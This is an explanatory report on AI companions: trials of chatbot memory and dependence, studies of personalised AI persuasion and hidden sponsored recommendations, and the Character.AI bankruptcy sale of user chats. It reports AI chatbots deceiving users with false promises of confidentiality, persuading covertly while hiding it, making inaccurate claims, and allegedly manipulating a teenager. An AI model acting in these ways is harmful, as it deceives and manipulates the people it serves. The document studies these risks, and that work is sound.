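The trials' short length is a bigger limitation. Participants talked to the chatbot for a total of 100 to 200 minutes in the four-week trial and 75 to 100 minutes in the five-day trial. Some companion users spend that long in an evening. Warmth can work from the first message, but a memory profile starts nearly empty and may need months to collect anything that matters. If so, short trials would favour warmth over memory.

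The content of the memory also matters. Half of the people in the four-week trial debated government policy, so their profiles would have contained views on taxes more often than confidences. In the five-day trial, the researchers assigned the topics and told the model to use its summary of past conversations discreetly, without saying that it had one. Companion apps openly show users that they remember, and this display may be what affects people.

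Most participants were also not looking for a companion. They had signed up for paid research and talked to an assistant with no romantic persona. Only 4% of those in the four-week trial had been using AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Replika users, many of whom feel closer to their companion than to a close friend, might react differently to memory.

Both trials also fixed the amount of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, did not switch memory on and off, but they gave participants more control over how much they used the chatbot. People who used it more each day tended to be more dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues cite the paper among the reasons for concern about heavy users. But the team randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation,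 not the hours, and people who are becoming dependent will spend more time on the chatbot, so the correlation doesn't show that heavier use causes dependence.

The researchers compared people whose chatbot remembered from the start with people whose chatbot never did, so nobody in either trial had a chatbot forget them after they had come to rely on its memory. Someone may gain little from being remembered and still be hurt when a companion they have used for two years forgets them.

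### People who already have a companion

Studies of real companion users cover the long and intimate relationships that the trials leave out, though they can't separate cause from effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot.

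The link between unhappiness and disclosure may only mean that unhappy people have more to confide. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use the app for companionship, so some of the unhappiness may have come before they used it.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding any that consisted only of role-played stories. Several people coded each history for 14 behaviours that can accompany emotional overreliance. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but only 9.8% of the users' messages contained any. The coders found harm that they could connect to the chatbot in 12 of the 114 histories (10.5%).

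The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours were talking about one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which nearly everyone who uses a companion app as intended will do. Signs of emotional dependence appeared in 16 histories, claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs in five, and compulsive return in one. Just five histories accounted for 61% of all the messages the coders marked.

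These few users are the people the trials were least likely to include. The average effect across 2,000 adults can be close to zero even if memory matters a great deal to a handful of them. But the chat histories can't show that it does, because the researchers had no comparable users without memory. The researchers also counted "dependency" as both a harm and a behaviour, so some of the overlap between harms and behaviours comes from the definitions. Half of the people whose donated files had usable dates gave histories that covered less than a day.

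The histories do show how a user can react when a companion fails to act as though it knows them. One man told his Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it replied with a question about his name. He was furious that it wasn't listening. Nguyen and colleagues count his distress as a harm, and it came from too little memory or attention.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that complaints about forgetting were also common in 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classed as probably written by teenagers or relevant to them. Users described repeatedly reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Some copied old conversations into a new account to keep the relationship going. The paper concludes that memory gives users a shared past with a chatbot, so lapses and deleted chats feel like damage to the relationship. Like the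 Reddit posts about Replika's 2023 update, these posts can't show how common such reactions are.

The same posts also suggest that memory is not enough for users to feel they still have the same companion. After an update changed a character's personality, one user wrote that the character was dead. This kind of loss can happen even when the account and chat history survive. Another user could have rebuilt a character on a different service but expected that it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

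## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

In the trials that switched chatbot memory on and off, memory did little to make people more attached to the chatbot. It might still help a chatbot change people's minds, but the only way to show that is to compare arguments that use remembered details with equally good generic ones.

The results of the best-known experiments conflict. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that advertisements and political appeals were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024). Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from matching political arguments to facts such as age and party (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a benefit in live debates (*On the conversational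 persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) but have since corrected the key figure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran by far the largest experiments and found a benefit of less than half a point on a 100-point scale (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

| Experiment | People | What the model knew | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of the personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
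| Matz and colleagues, final study | 297 | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | What people say they would pay | +$117 for a trip to Rome, unclear for trainers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 in the US | One to nine facts, such as age, religion and party | Generic argument | Support for a policy, in points out of 100 | −1.4, could be chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and party | GPT-4 without these facts | Agreement after a debate | Odds 49% higher, could be chance |
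| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in the UK | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | AI without this information | Agreement with a policy, in points out of 100 | +0.43 |

The two 2024 papers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken these, so the papers' numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the study designs still explain much of the disagreement.

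### Matched, mismatched and generic

Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3 for an iPhone advertisement aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the first. The team ran 33 such tests on several products, causes and traits, with 1,788 participants in all. Matching the message to the person had a statistically significant effect in 20 of the tests.

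Most of these tests compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person. An introvert who prefers the quiet advertisement may simply dislike the loud one, and like the quiet one no more than a generic one. The final study therefore included generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote each participant an advertisement based on their most pronounced trait, which the team knew from earlier surveys. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. When the same people rated both, the gap was $58. For Nike trainers, neither comparison showed a clear difference.

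Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some participants read an argument based on facts about themselves, some read one based on false facts, some read a generic one, and some read nothing. Compared with the group that read nothing, support for the policy was 6.20 points higher with the generic argument, 4.83 points higher with the correctly targeted one and 3.12 points higher with the wrongly targeted one. Accurate personal data therefore looked helpful when compared with false data (a gain of 1.7 points), but not when compared with no data (a loss of 1.4 points). Neither difference was statistically significant, though the wrongly targeted arguments did significantly worse than the generic ones.

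*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, found a similar penalty. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies. Memory profiles contain mistakes, as the audit of ChatGPT's memories found, so a companion that uses a wrong note about Colin may persuade him less than one with no notes about him.

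Even accurate facts didn't help GPT-4. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is listening. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced a varied group to its most common opinion and written something stereotyped. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they stress that they never concluded that AI can't personalise persuasion. They tested one model with one style of prompt, and expected later experiments to find effects that theirs had missed.

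### A debate result and its correction

The study by Salvi and colleagues seemed to test whether knowing the person makes an AI more persuasive. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

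GPT-4 with personal data did best. Compared with debating an uninformed human, it raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%, and news of the study often reduced it to that figure. But the two opponents differed in two ways, since one was an AI and also had the data. To isolate the data, personalised GPT-4 has to be compared with plain GPT-4, which raised the odds by 21.9%. The ratio is

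1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

The data raised the odds by about 49%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error, which changed the P value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). The plausible effect ranges from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase, and they no longer claim to have shown that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

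Despite the correction, the data may still have made GPT-4 more persuasive. An increase of 49% would be large, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was real. The study's other results give little support to the idea that the data helped. Human debaters given the same six facts did no better than those without them, and GPT-4's arguments had much the same style with and without the data.

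### Liking an argument and being moved by it

Personalisation tends to look more effective in studies that ask people how persuasive a message is than in studies that measure a change of opinion or behaviour. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their opinion.

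The same gap appears in one of Matz's sub-studies, where each person saw a single advertisement or speech. People rated messages matched to them as more effective, but matching had no clear effect on the hypothetical amounts they said they would spend or donate. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* measured real engagement with AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. Versions personalised for four demographic groups did not get significantly more engagement than unpersonalised versions.

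A chatbot's manner may also change how people feel about it without reliably changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect their donations. A user who says a companion "really gets me" is describing a real experience, but that doesn't show that the companion can change their behavior.

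Meta-analyses haven't settled the question. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertising generally works better than generic advertising. The outcomes included attitudes and intentions, and the advertisements were not necessarily written by AI. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. They could conclude little about personal data because only one of the studies they reviewed explicitly used it, according to the paper's preprint.

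### Half a point out of nine

Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that personal data might matter more in a conversation, where a model can adapt as it goes, than in a single message. The 2025 experiments tested this. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, explained their view in writing, and then talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and afterwards the participants rated their agreement again.

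The team supplied personal data in three ways. In the first experiment, the prompt for some participants included their initial rating and their written explanation. In the second, the team trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine more facts about the person, including age, party and how much the issue mattered to them. The last method used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, with or without the same information about the person.

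Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Suppose Colin starts at 40 out of 100 on a proposal to raise fuel duty and an average conversation takes him to 49.4. The share of that movement that comes from knowing about him is roughly

0.43 / 9.4 ≈ 4.6%

If the model had known nothing about him, he would have ended at about 49. No method in any of the experiments added more than one point, and even one point would be only about 11% of the total.

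Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so knowing about the person added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

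Talking to GPT-4.5 also moved people 52% more than reading a message it had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found neither interactive chats nor customised messages clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger British experiments contradict their result on conversation but support their result on customising, which added little.

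One possible reason is that a conversation makes some of the data redundant. Someone who opposes a higher fuel duty because they drive to work will probably mention their commute within a few messages, and a model without a profile can then respond to it just as well as a model that had read about it beforehand.

Another is that the same arguments may work on most people. Microtargeting can only help if different people need different arguments, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages move people of all kinds in broadly similar ways. But a small average is also compatible with a large effect on a few. In an invented example, one argument moves everybody by 9 points, but 2 people in 100 would move by 29 if they heard a different one. A model that can recognise those two achieves an average of

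0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 29 = 9.4

If personalization moved two people in a hundred by an extra 20 points each and had no extra effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. An average would also hide the harm done by the simulated chatbot therapist that learned to give harmful advice to 2% of its users. So the 2025 result is strong evidence that profiles of this kind don't make AI much more persuasive to the public as a whole, but weaker evidence about the most susceptible people.

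### Beating experts, and wearing off

An AI model can be very persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On political issues, the AI shifted people's views 8.2 points more than members of the public did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and researched them in advance.

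The paper's description of its methods doesn't mention giving the AI any personal data. On political issues, the models were instructed to argue with information, and their advantage seems to have come from quantity. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

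Most of the effect had worn off when 2,782 participants rated the same political issues again 5 to 10 months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

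The AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with donations from people who had talked about something unrelated. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. When they got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

A companion doesn't have to rely on one conversation, though. It can return to a subject every evening and use a stored note to pick up where the last attempt ended. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repetition would keep the effect at 12.9 points or increase it. Even a temporary effect can be enough to change a decision. If Colin's companion talks him into selling his house, it makes little difference that he would have changed his mind by the spring.

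### Sales talk inside the answer

The political experiments measured opinions about matters most people can't act on directly. Shopping is closer to how a company might use a chatbot's influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read e-books choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

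| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. To calculate the detection score, each participant was given the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing, and these scores were averaged. Most people noticed nothing, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The labels and the warning raised detection but did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose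 a sponsored book.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the system couldn't match them to each reader, yet readers still chose them nearly three times as often with the chatbots as with the search page. The chatbots did often tailor the sales pitch, presenting sponsored books as right for the particular reader far more often than they did other books. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of this tailoring, but the link was stronger for two other tactics, adding warnings about the non-sponsored books and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so these links may not be causal.

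The stakes were low enough that about two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, whichever version they had used. OpenAI also says it keeps its advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment shows what would become possible if a company dropped that separation. Salvi and colleagues think an advertiser who also matched products to users could do better still, but they did not test this. An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also hid simulated advertisements in a chatbot's replies and chose the brands at random. Its researchers initially let participants believe the study was about chatbot personalities, so that nobody would look for the advertisements.

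### A memory for what works

All the profiles in these experiments described the person. A system that talks to someone for years could also record how that person reacts to persuasion. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built such a system to sell motor insurance. Its AI agent negotiates with the same customer at each year's renewal.

MERIT keeps four kinds of notes on each customer: what happened in earlier conversations, the customer's current state of mind as a negotiator, which strategies worked, and what each side conceded. To prepare the system, the researchers have it write three replies at each point in old conversations. A referee scores them, and the best goes into a library for that customer with an explanation of why it worked. In a new conversation, MERIT retrieves the relevant notes and explanations and adds them to the prompt. If Colin were a customer, the library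 might record that he ignores statistics about accidents but gives way when the agent recalls the week he spent without a car.

Kirti and colleagues report persuasive appeal scores of 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 on two underlying models, higher than those of other memory systems. These scores rate what the system wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind or renewed a policy. The customers were 60 invented characters, and a language model wrote most of their side of the conversation. Simulated customers with personalities written in advance are also likely to be more predictable than real ones. MERIT shows that a developer can build a memory for persuasion with existing tools, but gives no evidence of how well it would work on people.

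### Months of real confidences

None of these experiments tested persuasion by a companion that held months of a person's real disclosures. The five-day Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues came closest, but its chatbot gave advice instead of arguing for a position the researchers had chosen.

A companion's memory may well matter more than the profiles in the experiments. Age and party are clues to what people like Colin tend to think, and GPT-4 may have misread such clues. A companion has notes on what Colin himself wants and fears. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Jacob Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, compares AI to "an individual seller with all the information possible", and no experiment has given a model anything like that much. Colin's private life also has far more bearing on whether he should sell the house, call his former wife or take out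 a loan than on sanctions against China. And a companion can time its appeal for the evening when he is most likely to give in, whereas the researchers decided when every conversation in these experiments took place.

He would also hear it from something he trusts. The persuaders in the 2026 contest were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which text messages between friends were unusually effective at getting people to vote. But this argument is about the relationship, and a warm chatbot might earn the same trust without storing any personal data.

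Other evidence suggests that knowing the person adds little. The written explanations in the 2025 experiments added less than a point, even though they were in the person's own words and about the subject of the conversation, which makes them more relevant than most of what a companion would have on file. More data didn't clearly help in the earlier study either, where arguments based on nine facts worked about as well as arguments based on one. Another chatbot could learn whatever a companion has stored about Colin's mortgage by asking him, and people readily tell chatbots such things. His answer would also be up to date, while a note from the spring might be wrong by the autumn and make the argument worse.

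For political opinions, the second case is much stronger because it rests on tens of thousands of conversations. For private decisions, neither side has data. The two sides disagree about whether months of notes let a companion find an argument, or a moment to make it, that it could not find by asking a few questions the same evening. Researchers could test this with people who already have a companion by letting it use its notes with half of them and only ask questions with the rest. Having it argue about someone's divorce would be unethical, but it could argue for one charity over another while the researchers measure how much people donate to each.

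## Character.AI: the sale of a companion platform with its users' chats

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since found a buyer for the platform. The buyer would also get the accounts and chat histories of adult users. The sale still needs approval from a court in Delaware, which is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Users role-play with its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. A user may confide one thing to a therapist character and another to a boyfriend character, but the company has both conversations. The states that oppose the sale say the company links every chat to the user's profile.

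### What the chatbots promised and what the policy allowed

A Character.AI chatbot, asked whether conversations were private, described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes this exchange from a filing by the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that two consumer groups got a similar answer when they tested a chatbot posing as a therapist: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

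However, the privacy policy warned in places that the company may disclose information that identifies users, and it allowed the company to transfer such information if the business was sold. The company also trains its models on users' chats. Its documentation, which Jones cites, acknowledges that the chats may contain personal information.

Probably nobody at the company wrote the chatbots' promises of confidentiality. A model playing a therapist produces what a therapist would say, and therapists promise confidentiality. But a false promise can still lead people to disclose things they would otherwise keep private, which is influence through deception even if no person wrote the promise. No one has measured how many users believed these promises.

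The company updated its policy on 1 July 2026, when, according to the Trustee, it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee asked what earlier versions had said about a sale and how users had learned of the changes. *Character.AI 破產出售與使用者對話紀錄的處置* (2026), a digest of the case by the anoni.net community, cites an archived version from August 2025, which said that the company may disclose "certain information" in a merger or a sale of assets. Users could have learned this by reading the policy closely, but asking the chatbot would have given them the opposite impression.

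According to the digest, the company said in court papers that it does not share the content of chats for advertising, and that users in Britain and the EU can refuse to have their data used for training.

### The Garcia lawsuit and Kentucky's claims

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had used an emotionally manipulative chatbot to draw him into a sexually exploitative relationship and had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) retells her allegations in more detail. The chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*, allegedly encouraged him to engage only with it. Within a month or two after he started using the app, his parents noticed that he had become withdrawn. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single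 day without the character.

If these allegations are true, they describe both manipulation and emotional dependence, though a character needs no stored profile to behave in this way.

On the day Garcia sued, the company announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline and a notice after an hour of continuous use. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide in 2026. Jones reports that the Garcia case ended in October with a settlement and dismissal, so her claims never went to trial.

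Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026. Much of its complaint concerns sexual content and self-harm, but it also accuses the company of reusing people's chats to fine-tune its model without their consent, a practice it calls "participatory finetuning". It alleges that the company concealed its use of children's data to improve the model and earn subscription revenue. Jones adds that, according to Kentucky, the company did not get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. The state wants an injunction, restitution and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

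These claims are unproven. The company mentions training on chats in its documentation, so the argument about concealment may depend on what users knew when they wrote their chats, and whether a 12-year-old could agree to the training at all. According to the complaint, until late 2025 the app accepted any date of birth a user typed in. If so, the company could not have reliably known which chats came from children.

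Training on children's chats would raise concerns about manipulation as well as privacy. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that a model trained on people's reactions can learn to treat susceptible people differently. Nobody has shown that Character.AI's models learned to do this.

### From the filing to the ombudsman

Character.AI filed for protection under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts and sells what it owns. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), published on the company's blog, Disney became the "stalking horse" for some of the assets, or the opening bidder whose offer others have to beat. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI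 remove Disney's characters. The licence did not include the app or users' chats, and the platform would close if nobody else wanted to run it.

On 14 October a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the court. The notice was a warning that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, not a lawsuit or a formal objection (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general said he wanted to stop the company from using bankruptcy to sell "highly personal information to the highest bidder" (quoted in Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026).

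The US Trustee objected on 27 October and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy. The Trustee was especially concerned about minors' data, health information and anything else users would reasonably expect to stay private.

According to the anoni.net digest, American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information only if the company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, forbids transferring such information to an unaffiliated party. The sale must then either comply with the policy or go through an ombudsman's review and a court hearing. A company can therefore avoid the restriction by reserving the right to transfer everything. It can also change which rules apply to chats it already has by rewriting its policy before filing, which is why the update of 1 July mattered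 to the Trustee.

Character.AI replied that no ombudsman was necessary because its policy permitted the transfer, and that it had too little cash for a much longer process. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender that held financial data on about 600,000 customers, made a similar argument about its own policy after it went bankrupt in 2022, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article.

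At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon strongly encouraged the company to accept an ombudsman but did not require one until later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court ordered a review of any sale involving accounts, chats or AI-related assets. On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson to carry out the review.

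### A $10 million bid and the states' objection

By then Character.AI had chosen a stalking horse, or opening bidder, for everything outside Disney's licence. It chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC on 14 November, a day after that firm was formed in Delaware. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities in return for the app, the AI models, users' chats and Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

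The signed contract dealt with privacy mainly by protecting the buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, sets out its terms. It required a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent and free the buyer from liability for conversations from before the sale. Character.AI's assurances about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. In October the states had listed nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's contract template contained none of them.

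The coalition, which now had 42 attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed its objection to this deal on 20 November. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale would also include IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged, according to *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

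The states' main complaint was about what the buyer could do with the chats. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon, says the buyer would have no duty to honour a user's request to delete data and could sell the chats again. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was less pessimistic. She told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a new owner, although the owner could change its practices if users agreed, and some might agree in return for an incentive. Even if she is right, users would be relying on a policy that the Trustee found opaque. The judge could remove the doubt by writing duties into the order that approves the sale, but the contract of 16 November made the sale conditional on the order imposing no duties that the buyer hadn't accepted.

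### The auction

On 2 December the company announced the auction's winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million.

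| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $10 million in cash, plus liabilities | $20 million |
| Winning bid | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |
| What it would get | Brand, website, apps and AI models | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property, and some of the company's legal claims |
| Accounts and chats | Adults' only, according to the company | None |

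If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform. Character.AI expects to complete both sales around 31 December if the court approves them.

### A running service or a sale of data

Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will continue to operate the platform, and the chats are moving with it so people can keep their characters and histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The company also says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

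The company has a fair point about continuity. When Luka changed Replika in 2023, some users grieved as though they had lost someone, and closing Character.AI or wiping its histories could affect people attached to its characters similarly. The deal also differs from another bankruptcy sale that autumn, in which the prospective buyer would not continue the business. Smalley reports that Google offered Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying, $10 million for employees' personal data to train Google's models.

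But people who have already left don't benefit from continuity, and the chats they left behind are of no use to them. The service had 12 million monthly users worldwide according to the Trustee's filing, and more than 20 million worldwide according to the states' notice. Even if all 12 million users in the Trustee's count were American and had one account each, 9 million of the 21 million American accounts would belong to people who no longer use the service regularly. Many of these people may not know about the sale.

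The promise about minors also has gaps. An account registered to an adult may belong to a child who entered a false date of birth. Someone who confided in a character at 15 may be 18 now, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the sale would include those old chats. It also doesn't rule out selling AI models trained on minors' chats.

Saubestre thinks that, at a minimum, customers' data should go to a buyer only if they opt in. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, it resisted demands for more consent, calling them impractical with 13 million customers, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute article. Several states eventually agreed not to oppose the company's sale, on conditions that included a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. The sale, to a research institute controlled by 23andMe's founder, closed in July 2025.

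An opt-in looks more practical for Character.AI than the objection implies. The platform could ask active users for consent the next time they open the app and delete the chats of those who never reply. The buyer would lose a large archive, but a company that only wants to run the service has little need for the chats of users who have left.

### What remains in a model after the chats are gone

Suppose the company deletes every chat by a minor before the sale. A model trained on those chats would not change. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, in a long series of small steps. In simplified form, one step is

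**w**₁ = **w**₀ − η**g**

where **w**₀ holds the weights before the step, **w**₁ holds them afterwards, η sets the size of the step, and **g** is a correction computed from the chats in that batch. The next step starts from **w**₁, so the influence of those chats runs through every later version of the model. Deleting the files doesn't subtract **g**, and by then it has mixed with the effects of everything else the model learned from. The sure way to remove its influence is to go back to an earlier version and repeat the training without the chats.

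Users' chats can leave two kinds of trace in a model trained on them. One is memorised personal information, which people can sometimes extract. Jones notes that European data protection authorities have warned about this. The other is a habit the model learns from the chats. As a hypothetical example, if lonely teenagers replied more often to characters that sulked, a model trained to get replies could learn to sulk, and would go on doing so even if no one could recover a sentence from the teenagers' chats. For manipulation, a learned habit may be the more serious trace, because it affects users whose data the company never collected.

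US regulators have dealt with this problem before by requiring companies to destroy models. In 2022 the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, the company behind WeightWatchers, and Kurbo, its programme for children, to destroy certain children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13. Another FTC order required Everalbum, a photo app company, to destroy models built with users' biometric data. The states cited such cases in their objection of 20 November, when they asked the judge to exclude certain categories of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. Jones argues that the judge should pause the sale until it is clear how the company built its models.

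Destroying a model removes both kinds of trace and stops a company from profiting from data it should not have had. But the remedy is drastic, because Character.AI's models are a large part of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for, and excluding them could end the deal or leave less money for creditors. The FTC was enforcing the law against companies it accused of collecting data improperly, while Judge Shannon is supervising a sale and nobody has yet proved Kentucky's allegations.

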